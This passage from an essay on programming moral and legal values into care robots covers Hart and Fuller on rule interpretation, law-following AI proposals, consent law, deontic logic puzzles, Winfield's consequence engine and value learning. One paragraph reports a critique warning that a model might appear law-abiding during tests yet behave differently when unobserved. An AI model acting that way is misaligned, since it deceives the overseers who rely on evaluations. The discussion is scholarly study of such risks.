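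A longer definition of "vehicle" wouldn't remove the problem, because nobody can foresee every object that someone might bring to the park. Hart also argued that the people who made the rule wanted peace and quiet but may never have thought about a child with an electric toy car. Until the case comes up, they haven't decided whether a little less quiet is worth the child's fun, so a programmer can't find the answer by studying their intentions.

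Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, doubted that words alone make even the clear cases clear. He imagined some patriots wanting to put a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but it won't run anyone over or disturb the peace. To decide whether the rule forbids it, people have to ask what the rule is for. A hospital robot that accompanies a patient on a walk raises the same question, since it has wheels and a motor.

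Legislators sometimes choose vague words deliberately. A law might require "reasonable" care or a "proportionate" response because any exact rule would give bad results in some cases. To decide whether care was "reasonable", a judge weighs the danger, the burden of avoiding it and what people can fairly expect of each other. Engineers could replace the word with a number, as Esterle and colleagues did with "substantially higher", but they would then be deciding in advance what the legislators had left for somebody to judge on the facts.

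### Can language models interpret the law?

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Law-Following AI* that the need to translate laws into code, which earlier scholars took for granted, is now a much smaller problem. Current language models can reason about ordinary legal texts "with some reliability", and the paper expects future AI agents to find the relevant laws, keep up with changes and consult lawyers in hard cases. O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to require such agents to refuse illegal orders, at least in high-stakes work such as government. Otherwise, they warn, some agents will act as "AI henchmen", which break the law whenever it helps their owners.

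The proposal is about software that does office work, and O'Keefe and colleagues deliberately left robotics out. But a robot that runs on a language model could read laws in the same way. It could recognise that a memorial truck is harmless, or that a jam clearing on the motorway isn't overtaking. The laws would no longer need to be translated into formulas, the step that caused so many difficulties above.

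Hart's park is a poor test of this claim because a model has probably read many discussions of it, so less familiar cases are better. In 2025, Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that earlier researchers had given to 31 American federal judges. The judges' decisions depended more on how sympathetic the defendant was than on precedent, but GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy. This is encouraging for anyone who wants machines to apply rules consistently, but less so where a law depends on terms such as "reasonable", which sometimes call for sympathy.

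The same year, Abhishek Purushothama and colleagues asked several models whether the words of a legal text covered particular situations. Changing the format of the question could change a model's answer completely, and the models' answers agreed only weakly or moderately with people's. Models' apparent cultural values shift in a similar way, so a hospital that tests a robot by rewording questions should include legal questions, such as whether a patient has refused.

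Kolt and colleagues, including O'Keefe, are more cautious than the 2025 article. They wrote in January 2026 that AI systems couldn't yet make the complex moral judgments that some legal reasoning requires. They also point out that someone has to choose how a model interprets the law. A model that follows a law's wording strictly would exclude Fuller's truck, but one that follows its purpose would probably let it in. This choice is more than a technical one because judges disagree about which method is right.

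A model can also interpret a law correctly and then break it. Kolt and colleagues note that most tests measure how well models perform legal tasks, and few measure whether they obey the law while doing other work. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a critique of O'Keefe's proposal, warns that a model might appear law-abiding during tests and behave differently when nobody is checking. The field is still young, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarise the ideas of more than forty scholars who met in August 2025, without trying to state a consensus.

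Even a model that interpreted the law as well as a judge would lack the court procedures that help make law attractive as a source of values. In court, both sides present their evidence and the loser can often appeal, while a robot at a bedside has a few seconds and hears one side. A hospital could replace some of those procedures by keeping a record of the robot's decisions, letting patients complain, and having a person review the doubtful cases.

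### When the law and morality disagree

A robot that always obeys the law will act unjustly when the law requires it. In the United States, the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 required ordinary citizens to help capture people who had escaped from slavery. An elected Congress passed it, although enslaved people had no vote. Many citizens broke the law by hiding people who had escaped, but an obedient robot would have helped capture them.

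O'Keefe and colleagues worry about the opposite danger, that an official will order machines to do something illegal. A law-following robot would refuse, which protects people unless the official can change the law first. One answer is to let robots refuse to carry out seriously unjust laws, but then someone has to decide which laws are that unjust. If a company decides, it gives up much of the legitimacy it hoped to gain from using law.

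Many wrongs are legal. In England and most of the United States, a stranger who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond usually has no legal duty to help. A robot guided only by the law could pass by, although Asimov's First Law, despite its faults, would have made it stop. Few laws would forbid a care robot from telling a lonely patient that her son is too busy to visit when he has forgotten.

Breaking a rule is sometimes the right thing to do. If a child runs into the road, a car should cross a solid line to avoid her, provided the other lane is empty. Many legal systems recognise this through a defence of necessity, so it would be a legal mistake as well as a moral one for a robot to treat every traffic rule as absolute. O'Keefe and colleagues consider central parts of criminal, constitutional and basic tort law (the law on compensation for harm) much more important than niche rules, and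 they are open to letting an AI take some legal risk.

Laws also differ between countries. German law, unlike English law, makes it a crime not to help in an accident when one reasonably could. Kolt and colleagues list several places whose law an AI system might follow, including where it operates, where its servers are, and where its developer or user is. The choice is often easier for a robot than for a chatbot, because a robot's body is in one place. A robot that pulls a child out of a pond in Munich should follow German rescue law, even if its software runs in Ireland. But if it also records the child's face and sends the video to the United States, several countries' privacy laws may apply.

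### What the law asks of robots' makers

The law currently imposes duties on the people and companies that make and use robots, not on the robots. Some recent American laws come close to judging the machine's own conduct, though they still place the duties on developers. Kolt and colleagues point out that California's and New York's laws on advanced AI refer to actions, such as murder or theft, that would be crimes if a human committed them.

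Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI that exploits people's age or disability to distort their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. This would cover a care robot that took advantage of a patient's confusion to sell her dangerous supplements. Since August 2026, the Act has also required companies to design their systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious.

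The Act's strictest duties apply to AI that it classifies as high-risk. Makers must manage risks, keep technical documentation, build in automatic record-keeping and allow effective human oversight. The EU has postponed these duties. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as deciding which emergency patients to treat first, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Those products may include a care robot sold as a medical device.

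The EU's Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive, will apply from 20 January 2027. Most of it is ordinary safety engineering, but some requirements are new. Where relevant, a machine that learns and acts with some autonomy must respond to people appropriately and explain to its operators what it is going to do and why. It must not act outside its defined task and area of movement. Makers must also consider the psychological stress that interacting with a machine may cause, so a robot that frightens or harasses patients could be a legal problem even if it never touches them.

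These laws regulate how companies design and supervise robots, but they leave most moral decisions open, including what to do when a patient refuses her pill.

### Consent law and the refused dose

The law on medical consent gives more direct guidance. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires staff to presume that an adult can make her own decisions unless they establish that she can't. An unwise choice doesn't prove that she can't. She lacks capacity only if a problem with her mind or brain leaves her unable to understand the relevant information, remember it for long enough, weigh it, or communicate a decision. Staff must consider her capacity for each decision, and it can change during the day.

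A competent patient can refuse treatment even if she will die without it. In 2002, a paralysed woman known as Ms B asked her hospital to switch off her ventilator, and the doctors refused. After hearing evidence from her and from psychiatrists, the judge found that she had capacity and ruled that the hospital had been treating her unlawfully. If the law protects such a serious refusal, it also protects a competent patient who turns down a daily tablet. The robot should accept her refusal and record it. It can tell the nurse, but neither may force her to take the tablet.

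Consent law also helps with the patient who mumbles "later". Before staff conclude that a patient can't decide, they must take all practicable steps to help her. For a robot, this could mean waiting until she is awake, checking that her hearing aid is in, or explaining why the tablet is a different colour. Coming back in an hour to help her isn't nagging. If the robot still suspects she can't understand the decision, it should fetch a nurse rather than assess her capacity itself.

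Hiding the tablet in her jam would be unlawful if she has capacity. If she lacks it, the law sometimes permits hidden medicine in her best interests, but the staff should first discuss it with the prescriber, a pharmacist and usually her family, and record their reasons. A robot that finds an instruction to hide a tablet could check for this record and refuse if there isn't one.

The answers would be different in other countries. Israel's Patient's Rights Act of 1996 lets an ethics committee approve treatment that a patient in serious danger has refused. The committee must first hear the patient and find that she received the relevant information, that the treatment is expected to greatly improve her condition, and that she will probably consent afterwards. A robot moved from London to Tel Aviv would need a new rule for refusals that put a patient in serious danger, but not for the refusal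 of a mild sleeping pill.

Consent law gives the least guidance on reminders. In 1992, the English Court of Appeal held that a patient's refusal of a blood transfusion might not count if her mother's influence had overpowered her own will. Agreement obtained by pressure is doubtful for the same reason. If a robot asks so often that an exhausted patient swallows the tablet just to make it leave, she may not have validly consented. But no court has decided how many reminders would make consent invalid, so the ward would have to set a limit, preferably after asking the patient what she finds helpful.

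## What happens when moral values are written as rules for a robot?

The top-down method gives a robot stated principles to follow. For example, a ward might turn respect for the patient into a rule that the robot can give only two reminders. Patients and staff can read such rules in advance, but somebody has to connect each rule to things the robot can detect and decide what the robot should do when rules conflict.

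### From a value to a sensor reading

Oliver Bendel, who works on machine ethics at a Swiss business school, has designed a robot vacuum cleaner that spares ladybirds. An ordinary one sucks up beetles along with crumbs. In *LADYBIRD*, Bendel (2017) starts from the value that people shouldn't hurt or kill animals, especially harmless or useful ones. Ladybirds are harmless, and they are useful because they eat aphids that damage plants, so the norm for the robot is not to suck them up.

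This norm already leaves out much of the value. Some people use a vacuum cleaner to get rid of spiders, woodlice and flies, so the design does not protect these animals. Spiders are useful too, but fewer people like them. Bendel admits that the exception contradicts the animal-friendly approach.

The next step is to define a ladybird in terms of sensor readings. Bendel proposes three tests. A colour sensor detects red or yellow, a pattern-recognition program checks for dots of the right size and spacing, and an image-recognition program checks the whole animal. A piece of pizza can be red with dots, so the robot needs to combine the tests. Even then it will make mistakes. Some ladybirds are black with red spots and would fail a test for red insects with dark spots. If engineers loosen the tests, the robot will spare more ladybirds but also stop more often for pieces of pizza. Their choice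 determines how many insects die for a clean floor, though it may look purely technical.

The robot then follows a decision tree, in which the answer to each question leads to another question or to an action. If nothing is in its path, it keeps cleaning. If something is, it checks whether the object is an animal and, if so, how big. A cat is safe because it is too large for the nozzle, but a ladybird could be sucked in. The robot should therefore stop in front of the ladybird and tell anyone at home, so that they can carry the insect outside. If nobody is home, the robot can't finish cleaning and the ladybird stays indoors. Bendel also considers collecting insects in a separate container, which would let the robot carry on but might injure them.

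His moral assumptions are, as he admits, "crude and simple", but he writes them down. Each branch of the tree has numbered notes explaining the moral, commercial or safety reasons for it, and the manufacturer could print these in the manual. An owner who thinks spiders deserve protection can find which branch to change.

Moral values are harder to write as rules when a robot deals with people. *Machine Ethics*, by Winfield, Michael and colleagues, describes a laboratory robot that monitors a conversation between a patient and a healthcare adviser. It measures how loudly the patient speaks, and detects when the patient stands up to leave or the adviser asks the patient to take medicine. In one test scenario, it intervenes when the patient yells. Loudness is easy to measure, but a patient may be shouting because they are angry, frightened or hard of hearing, and each of these calls for a different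 response.

### Ranking the values

LADYBIRD's values rarely conflict, because it can delay cleaning the floor. A care robot's values conflict more often, so its designers have to decide which take priority. Asimov put his Three Laws in a strict order. In *Writing a Moral Code*, McGrath and Gupta (2018) discuss a comic that shows the laws in other orders. In the comic, the worst results come from ranking obedience above not harming people.

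When a robot's laws are strictly ranked, a higher law overrides a lower one however small the harm at stake. Suppose a patient refuses a vitamin tablet. Her refusal counts as an order under the Second Law, but missing the tablet might harm her very slightly. The First Law forbids the robot to allow any harm, so it would have to keep pressing her. McGrath and Gupta imagine a robot that detects cancer in a passer-by and operates on him by force. But if a person's refusal always overrode the First Law, someone carrying a bomb could order the robot to leave him alone.

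In Robohub's *Beyond Asimov* (2016), the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers points out that Asimov's early stories treat the laws as forces of varying strength that can balance each other. In "Runaround", a casually given order draws a robot towards a pool of selenium while danger to itself drives it back, so it circles the pool. It stops circling only when a man deliberately puts himself in danger and the First Law overrides both forces.

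McGrath and Gupta suggest a partial order, drawn as a Hasse diagram, for values that people can't fully rank. An item outranks the lower items connected to it by lines, and items with no such connection are unranked relative to each other. In their example, the items are strings of zeros and ones, and one string outranks another if it is at least as high in every position and higher in at least one. So 1011 outranks 1001, but neither 0101 nor 0011 outranks the other.

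These strings could represent a care robot's options. Suppose a patient skips a dose and asks the robot not to tell anyone. The four digits record whether she takes the dose, whether the robot keeps her secret, whether the nurse finds out, and whether the robot is honest.

| Option | Dose taken | Secret kept | Nurse informed | Robot honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep quiet and leave the chart blank | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
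| Keep quiet and record that she took it | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tell the nurse | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The false record ranks below the blank one, so the robot should never choose it. But the ordering doesn't determine whether the robot should keep quiet or inform the nurse.

That doesn't mean the two options are equally good. If they were, any improvement to one would make it the better choice. Suppose keeping quiet would also persuade the patient to take the dose later. The first option would then score 1101, but it still wouldn't outrank 0011, because the nurse wouldn't know.

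McGrath and Gupta give the lives of twin children as an example of two things nobody can rank, and they wonder whether choosing between equals is a moral matter at all. A robot that can rescue only one twin can reasonably choose at random. But random choice is a poor way to decide whether to break a patient's confidence, because there are reasons on both sides that somebody should weigh. McGrath and Gupta also mention a design in which a robot with two unranked commands waits for a higher authority to choose. On a ward that authority would usually be a nurse, but the robot couldn't ask her without revealing the patient's secret.

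### Duties that follow a broken duty

A robot also needs rules for what to do after it has failed in a duty. Engineers can reason about these rules using deontic logic, which adds operators for obligation and permission to ordinary logic. O(p) means that p is obligatory. P(p) means that p is permitted, which is equivalent to ¬O(¬p), or its opposite not being obligatory. If O(¬p) is true, p is forbidden.

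*Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the axioms of standard deontic logic. One is that whatever is obligatory is also permitted, so nobody can have two contradictory duties. Another is that if O(p ⇒ q) and O(p) are both true, then so is O(q). But p doesn't follow from O(p), because people sometimes break rules.

In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm found a set of ordinary duties that this logic can't handle. A version for a care robot has four sentences:

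1. The robot ought to bring the noon dose.
2. If it brings the dose, it ought to tick the chart.
3. If it doesn't bring the dose, it ought not to tick the chart.
4. The robot doesn't bring the dose, because the lift is broken.

Anyone can see that these sentences are consistent and that the robot shouldn't tick the chart. Now let b stand for "the robot brings the dose" and t for "the robot ticks the chart". One natural translation is:

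1. O(b)
2. O(b ⇒ t)
3. ¬b ⇒ O(¬t)
4. ¬b

Lines 1 and 2 together imply O(t), meaning the robot ought to tick the chart, while lines 3 and 4 imply O(¬t), meaning it ought not to. The logic doesn't allow both, so the four lines contradict each other. Any statement follows from a contradiction in classical logic, so the robot could also derive a duty to throw the tablets away.

Rewriting line 2 as b ⇒ O(t) removes the contradiction. But in this logic an "if" sentence is true whenever its first part is false. Since the robot didn't bring the dose, the new line 2 is automatically true, and so is "If the robot brings the dose, it ought to set fire to the ward." Rewriting line 3 as O(¬b ⇒ ¬t) is worse, because the new line already follows from line 1, and lines 1 and 2 still imply O(t), so the robot ought to tick the chart for a dose it never brought. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic*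 (2026) uses the puzzle to teach students why logicians moved on from the standard system, in which every translation of the puzzle is either inconsistent or redundant.

The standard system fails because it describes only an ideal world, in which the robot brings the dose and ticks the chart, so it can't identify the second-best course. The logician Lennart Åqvist instead ranked possible situations from better to worse. The best is a delivered dose with a tick on the chart. If the dose isn't delivered, no tick is better than a false one. Once the lift breaks, the robot chooses the best situation still possible, so it leaves the chart blank.

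Duties of this kind are common in law. Under the European Union's data protection regulation, for example, companies must process personal data lawfully, and if they have processed it unlawfully, they must erase it on request.

### Defeasible rules and their costs

Engineers can also use defeasible rules, which hold unless an exception or a stronger rule defeats them. For example, one rule could require the robot to keep a patient's secrets, and a stronger one could require it to inform the nurse if a missed dose is dangerous. The robot would then keep quiet if the patient skipped a mild sleeping pill but inform the nurse if she skipped her heart medicine, because the second rule would defeat the first. These rules settle the choice that the partial order left open, but they don't rank confidentiality above or below health in every situation.

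Defeasible rules can also solve Chisholm's puzzle. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025), which discusses a version about a manager and a budget, requires the duties its rules produce to be consistent with the known facts. Once the robot has failed to bring the dose, the duty to bring it no longer applies. The duty to tick the chart depended on that duty, so it no longer applies either, and only the duty not to tick the chart remains.

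But if the broken duty disappears, the robot has no reason to apologise or to report the missing dose. Defeasible deontic logic, a system designed for legal reasoning, avoids this by listing each duty with its fallbacks in order. A robot could have the duty "bring the dose, or failing that, tell the nurse". If it doesn't bring the dose, it must tell the nurse, and the failure stays on record.

The record matters because exceptions and violations can look alike. The same 2025 paper discusses two rules about killing. Under the first, you ought not to kill a dog called Fido, but you ought to if he is attacking a child. Under the second, you ought not to kill anyone, but if you do, you ought to do it gently. Someone who kills Fido to save the child has done nothing wrong, but someone who murders gently has still broken the second rule. A robot that treated both as exceptions might conclude that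 it was allowed to break any rule that came with instructions for what to do if it was broken.

These repairs require somebody to check every pair of rules for conflicts and decide which rule takes priority in each conflict. Twenty rules form 190 pairs, though most never conflict. The repairs also mean that a new fact can overturn a conclusion the robot has already reached, so engineers can't assume that a robot that behaved well in one test will behave well in a similar case with one extra detail.

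Missing information causes another problem. Gupta and colleagues write duties in answer set programming, a language with two kinds of "not". The first means that something is definitely false, and the second means only that the program can't prove it true. Suppose a robot may offer a tablet if the patient is "not" allergic to it. With the first kind, the robot won't offer the tablet to anyone whose file doesn't mention allergies. With the second, it will offer the tablet to a patient whose allergy nobody has recorded. The programmer's choice between them affects how much risk patients face, but a nurse who read the rule only in English wouldn't know which one was used.

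### A robot that predicts consequences

Engineers can give a robot one general rule and let it work out the results of its actions, instead of writing a rule for each situation. Alan Winfield, a roboticist in Bristol, England, tried this with two colleagues. *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes a robot with a "consequence engine", a simulator that predicts what will happen to the robot and to people nearby after each possible action. The researchers use the example of a person walking towards a hole. They score the danger of each result from 0 (safe) to 10 (a fall into the hole), with a gentle collision scoring 4.

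| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 0 | 10 |
| Go straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Turn right and bump into the person | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the person would be equally safe whatever the robot did, the robot chooses an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it chooses the action least dangerous for the person. Here it turns right and bumps into the person.

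The researchers tested the idea with e-pucks, small wheeled robots. A second e-puck played the person. It could avoid obstacles but couldn't detect the hole, which existed only in software. In every run, the first robot drove into the other's path, made it swerve away from the hole, and then continued to its own goal.

The researchers then added a third robot as a second "person", also heading for the hole. Winfield (2014) gives the results of 33 runs in *on internal models part 2 ethical robot*. The robot rescued one of the others in 16 runs, both in three, and neither in 14, although it had time to save at least one. It repeated its calculation every half-second, and the answer sometimes changed. It would start towards one robot, turn towards the other, and reach neither in time, which Winfield calls "dithering".

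Winfield and his colleagues deliberately gave the robot no rule for choosing between the two, partly because they thought ethicists should write such a rule. It is reasonable to let ethicists decide who deserves rescue, but the robot didn't need that decision to avoid the 14 failures. If it had picked one of the two at random and stuck to its choice, it would probably have saved at least one nearly every time. A reader of Winfield's blog pointed out that Asimov had already described this in *The Robots of Dawn*, where modern robots choose at random between equal harms and don't hesitate afterwards.

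The experiment shows that a simple robot can act on predicted harm to others, but the researchers removed most of the difficulty of perceiving that harm. The robot got all positions from an external tracking system, and its world model was fixed in advance. The only harm was a fall into a hole, and robots that drove straight ahead stood in for people.

### Exceptions, perception and computing time

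Kuipers argues that no simple fixed set of moral rules can be adequate, whether Asimov's laws or the Ten Commandments. People constantly make exceptions that nobody has written down. McGrath and Gupta give the example of a driver who breaks the speed limit to get a relative to the emergency room. A care robot with a rule never to enter a resident's room without permission would need an exception if she were lying unconscious on the floor and couldn't give it.

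The best reply is to use rules where a robot meets a limited range of situations, as a vacuum cleaner does on a living-room floor. Bendel adds that such a robot doesn't need a morality that everyone accepts, because in a private home the owner's morality counts. This is convincing when the choice is whether to vacuum up a spider, at least if spiders have no moral claims of their own. A care home is harder because its residents, relatives and staff want different things and new situations come up every week. Even there, engineers could use fixed rules for narrow tasks, such as checking that a tablet is for the right patient.

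Prediction reduces the need to write exceptions, but it takes a lot of computing. Winfield's simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time on a laptop, so the robot could test about 30 actions every half-second, looking ten seconds ahead for each. In *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, Stenseke (2023) calculates how quickly the work grows when a robot must compare plans of several actions. With n possible actions, each used at most once, there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations. Four actions give 15 combinations, or 64 plans if the order matters, as it often does. Ten actions give 1,023 combinations and 9,864,100 ordered plans. Even if each plan took no longer to simulate than a single action, Winfield's robot would need almost two days to compare them all.

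These figures are for a robot that already knows what each plan will cause. Stenseke points out that calculating the probability of an outcome can also take too long to be practical when many causes interact, and that even a good approximation can take too long. He concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible.

Stenseke's results are about finding the best plan in the hardest cases, so they don't rule out useful robots. A robot can consider just a few promising actions, as a nurse does, instead of comparing ten million plans. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) reports that a later version of Winfield's engine, on humanoid Nao robots, simulated only a sample of the options. However, the sample may leave out the one action that would have prevented the harm. Fixed rules are faster, and Kuipers recommends simple ones for emergencies such as a child running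 into traffic, when there is no time to calculate.

Engineers can also prove that a robot's program applies its rules correctly. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) used model checking, in which a computer examines every possible run of a program, in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*. They gave a version of the consequence engine four possible actions and every combination of four bad outcomes. They proved that it would select an action predicted to put a person in the hole only if every other action was predicted to do the same. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) describes related checks on a robot that intercepts people heading for danger, with Asimov's laws as the ethical code being tested.

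Dennis and colleagues also modelled the rescue of two people on a grid of 25 squares. They proved that the robot would save anyone it knew to be in danger if it had a safe path to them. They couldn't prove that nobody would fall, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person. In this model the first person never fell, but the second fell about 72% of the time. The robot always began by moving to a corner near its goal, which often put the hole between it and the second person. The layout of the grid had the same effect as a rule favouring the first person, although nobody had decided that this person mattered more.

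Such a proof covers the program's choices, given its predictions, but it can't show that the predictions are true or the scores are right. Dennis and colleagues add that their engine looks only one action ahead and evaluates an outcome the same way in every context. This would be too simple for a robot in someone's home, where the need to report a danger may conflict with privacy.

When its rules don't cover a situation, a robot can ask a person what to do. This works well when a resident refuses a sleeping pill, since nothing bad will happen while the nurse finishes her round, but badly when someone is about to fall. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020), a survey of 48 ethical machines, points out that deciding not to act is also a moral decision. A robot that waits for instructions beside an unconscious resident has therefore made a moral decision.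 Its designers need to set how long it waits and what it does if nobody answers.

The robot must also recognise when it needs help. If it mistakes "later" for "yes", it won't call anyone, because its program has detected no problem.

### What researchers have built since 2025

Some developers now avoid formal logic by giving a robot's language model its rules in plain English. Others still use logic. In 2025, Gupta and colleagues showed how to run deontic rules in existing software. Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues describe the most complete recent robot system, which they tested in simulation, in *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026).

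A robot arm pushes a cube across a grid of nine squares to the opposite side. The middle square is forbidden. A yellow sign means the robot must first take the cube to a checkpoint. If the cube gets there without crossing the middle, the sign turns green and the middle square becomes permitted. The prohibition is therefore defeasible, meaning that an exception can override it. If the cube enters the middle illegally, the robot has a fallback duty to move it to the nearest legal square. The robot uses a learned model to predict where each push will send the cube, and discards any push that it predicts will break a rule.

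In 400 runs, the robot kept the cube out of forbidden squares 64.7% of the time, 5.9 times as often as a robot with the same planner but no legal rules. A third version treated violations as a penalty to weigh against distance, so it could cross the middle if the shortcut saved enough. As one would expect, it reached its goal far more often than it obeyed the law.

A robot that breaks a simple rule in a third of its runs isn't ready for a hospital. This one failed partly because it had to estimate the cube's position from camera images and sometimes got it wrong. When the researchers made it keep a safety margin to allow for this uncertainty, it obeyed the law in 88.7% of runs. It also reached its goal more often, because crossing the middle illegally could turn the sign red and stop the robot. Safety margins work less well for moral conditions that don't involve distance. An engineer can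 make the robot keep a cube four centimetres further from a line, but it is unclear what the equivalent would be when the robot isn't sure whether a patient has refused.

During some runs, the researchers also added a rule requiring the cube to go back to its starting square. Adding the rule put the robot in violation of it, but the fallback duty let the robot recover without reducing its success rate. A hospital that changed its policy mid-shift might therefore not have to restart its robots.

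Even the ban on the middle square was ambiguous. It could apply to the cube's centre or to the whole cube, and the robot could check the cube's position only after each step or all the way along its path. All of these readings are faithful to the rule, but they produced very different rates of obedience. A rule against entering a resident's room is ambiguous in the same way, because someone must decide whether a robot has entered if it stops in the corridor and reaches an arm through the door.

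## Can a robot learn moral values from human judgments and texts?

A robot's software can learn moral values from cases that experts have judged, from how people behave, or from huge collections of opinions and other texts, so engineers don't have to write every moral rule themselves. Someone still has to choose the examples for these bottom-up methods, and the same examples can often support more than one rule.

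### Principles from expert cases

Michael and Susan Anderson used a learning program to work out, from cases that people had already judged, how their medicine robot should balance its three duties. They explain in Scientific American that these are prima facie duties, which people should normally fulfil but may sometimes break for the sake of another duty. For example, someone may break a trivial promise to prevent serious harm.

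Here is an example of how such a program works, using invented numbers. Suppose the robot can either accept a refusal or challenge it with another reminder. Each action gets a score for each duty, from −2 for a severe violation to +2 for strong support. Experts then choose the right action in three cases.

| Refused drug | Action | Benefit | Harm avoided | Autonomy | Experts' choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
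| Vitamin tablet | Accept | −1 | 0 | +1 | Yes |
| Vitamin tablet | Challenge | +1 | 0 | −1 | No |
| Antibiotic for an infected wound | Accept | −1 | −1 | +1 | No |
| Antibiotic for an infected wound | Challenge | +1 | +1 | −1 | Yes |
| Arthritis drug that would let her walk again | Accept | −2 | 0 | +1 | No |
| Arthritis drug that would let her walk again | Challenge | +2 | 0 | −1 | Yes |

The program begins with the broadest rule, which is to challenge every refusal. The vitamin case contradicts this, so the program narrows the rule to "challenge if accepting scores −1 or lower on harm avoided". The new rule is right for the vitamin and the antibiotic but wrong for the arthritis drug, where accepting the refusal does no new harm but deprives the patient of a great benefit. The program therefore adds "or if accepting scores −2 on benefit", and the rule now fits all three cases.

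Under this principle, the robot should challenge a patient's refusal if accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote the patient's welfare. The Andersons' program produced the same principle from its own cases.

Their robot also recalculates its scores as time passes. Suppose missing the antibiotic does no harm at first, but the harm grows evenly to a maximum of 2 after eight hours. It reaches 1 after four hours, and the principle then favours a reminder. The robot e-mails the overseer only when the patient could come to harm or lose a considerable benefit.

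The robot learns only before it starts work, so staff can check the principle first and it won't learn bad behavior on the ward.

Three cases aren't enough to settle the principle, though. Another rule, which adds up each action's scores and challenges only if challenging has the higher total, also gives the experts' answer in every case in the table. The two rules disagree when a patient refuses a tablet whose only purpose is to prevent mild heartburn. Accepting her refusal scores 0, −1 and +1, and challenging it scores 0, +1 and −1. The totals are equal, so the robot would accept her refusal under the adding rule but challenge it under the learned principle. Choosing between the rules would require more judged cases.

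The number of possible cases also grows quickly with the number of duties. If each duty can have five possible scores, an action can have 125 combinations of scores on three duties and 15,625 on six. The Andersons imagine a more capable care robot, EthEl, which would do rounds, fetch a nurse for a distressed resident and recharge itself when its duty to maintain itself became urgent. They acknowledge that EthEl would need a more complicated principle.

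The Andersons also limit the method to narrow jobs, because they think most ethicists would agree about particular cases there, even while disagreeing about general theories. They wouldn't let a machine decide alone in a case where ethicists disagree. This is a sensible limit, but it could exclude some cases in which a patient refuses an important drug. English law leaves that decision to a competent patient, while the learned principle has the robot challenge her. The two are compatible if a challenge means one more reminder and a message to the nurse, but not if the robot keeps asking until she gives in.

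### Inferring values from behaviour

In ordinary reinforcement learning, engineers define a reward, a number that measures how good each result is, and a program learns the behaviour that earns the most reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it, so nobody has to judge cases. The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed the idea in 1998, and he and Andrew Ng published algorithms for it in 2000.

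Let π* be the way a person was observed to act. The program looks for a reward R such that, for every other way of acting π,

E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ) | π*] ≥ E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ) | π]

Here sₜ is the situation at time t, Σ adds up the rewards over time, and E averages over chance events. The number γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The formula means the person couldn't have earned more of this reward by acting differently.

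Suppose a robot watches a nurse whose patients sometimes refuse a tablet. She could spend ten minutes persuading them to take it, but she always leaves at once. The robot assumes that her reward has this form:

R = a × (wish respected) + b × (dose taken) − c × (minutes spent)

The first two items are 1 if they happen and 0 if they don't. Perhaps she cares about autonomy, with a = 5, b = 3 and c = 0. Leaving then scores 5 and persuading scores 3. Or perhaps she is in a hurry, with a = 0, b = 3 and c = 0.5. Leaving then scores 0 and persuading scores 3 − 5 = −2. Both explanations fit her behaviour, so the robot can't learn which is right by watching more refusals of this kind.

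The difference matters when a patient asks the nurse to stay for ten minutes and explain the tablet, even if the patient still refuses it afterwards. Leaving earns 0 under both sets of values. Staying earns 5 under the first set, so the nurse stays, but −5 under the second, so she leaves. A robot that had wrongly learned the second set would leave a patient who had asked for help.

A reward of zero for everything also satisfies the formula, because every action is then equally good. Researchers exclude such useless answers by adding assumptions, for example that the person's behaviour should be clearly better than the alternatives.

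People also fail to act on their values. A nurse may believe in explaining medicines but skip it because two colleagues are off sick. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that a program can't separate someone's values from their mistakes using behaviour alone, even if it prefers simple explanations. Engineers therefore have to make assumptions about how people make mistakes. A robot that infers its goals from how a ward's staff behave will pick up their bad habits, as a new nurse might.

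One improvement is to let the robot ask questions. In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a person and a robot pursue the same reward but only the person knows what it is. This gives the robot a reason to ask and the person a reason to teach it. Asking the nurse whether she would stay if a patient wanted an explanation could immediately show which of the two theories about her is right, if she answered honestly.

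The proposal has influenced how researchers define value alignment, the aim of making machines act in line with human values. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers and noticed that some define alignment as coordinating objective functions, probably because of the proposal. That definition suits a robot with one user better than a robot on a hospital ward, where patients and staff want different things.

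### Learning from millions of opinions

Researchers can also train a model directly on people's moral verdicts. The best-known attempt is Delphi, which Liwei Jiang and her colleagues presented in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021). They trained a language model on about 1.7 million examples of moral judgments, mostly from American crowd workers. A user could type in an action and get a short verdict. Delphi rated killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save one's child as acceptable, and exploding a nuclear bomb to save one's child as wrong.

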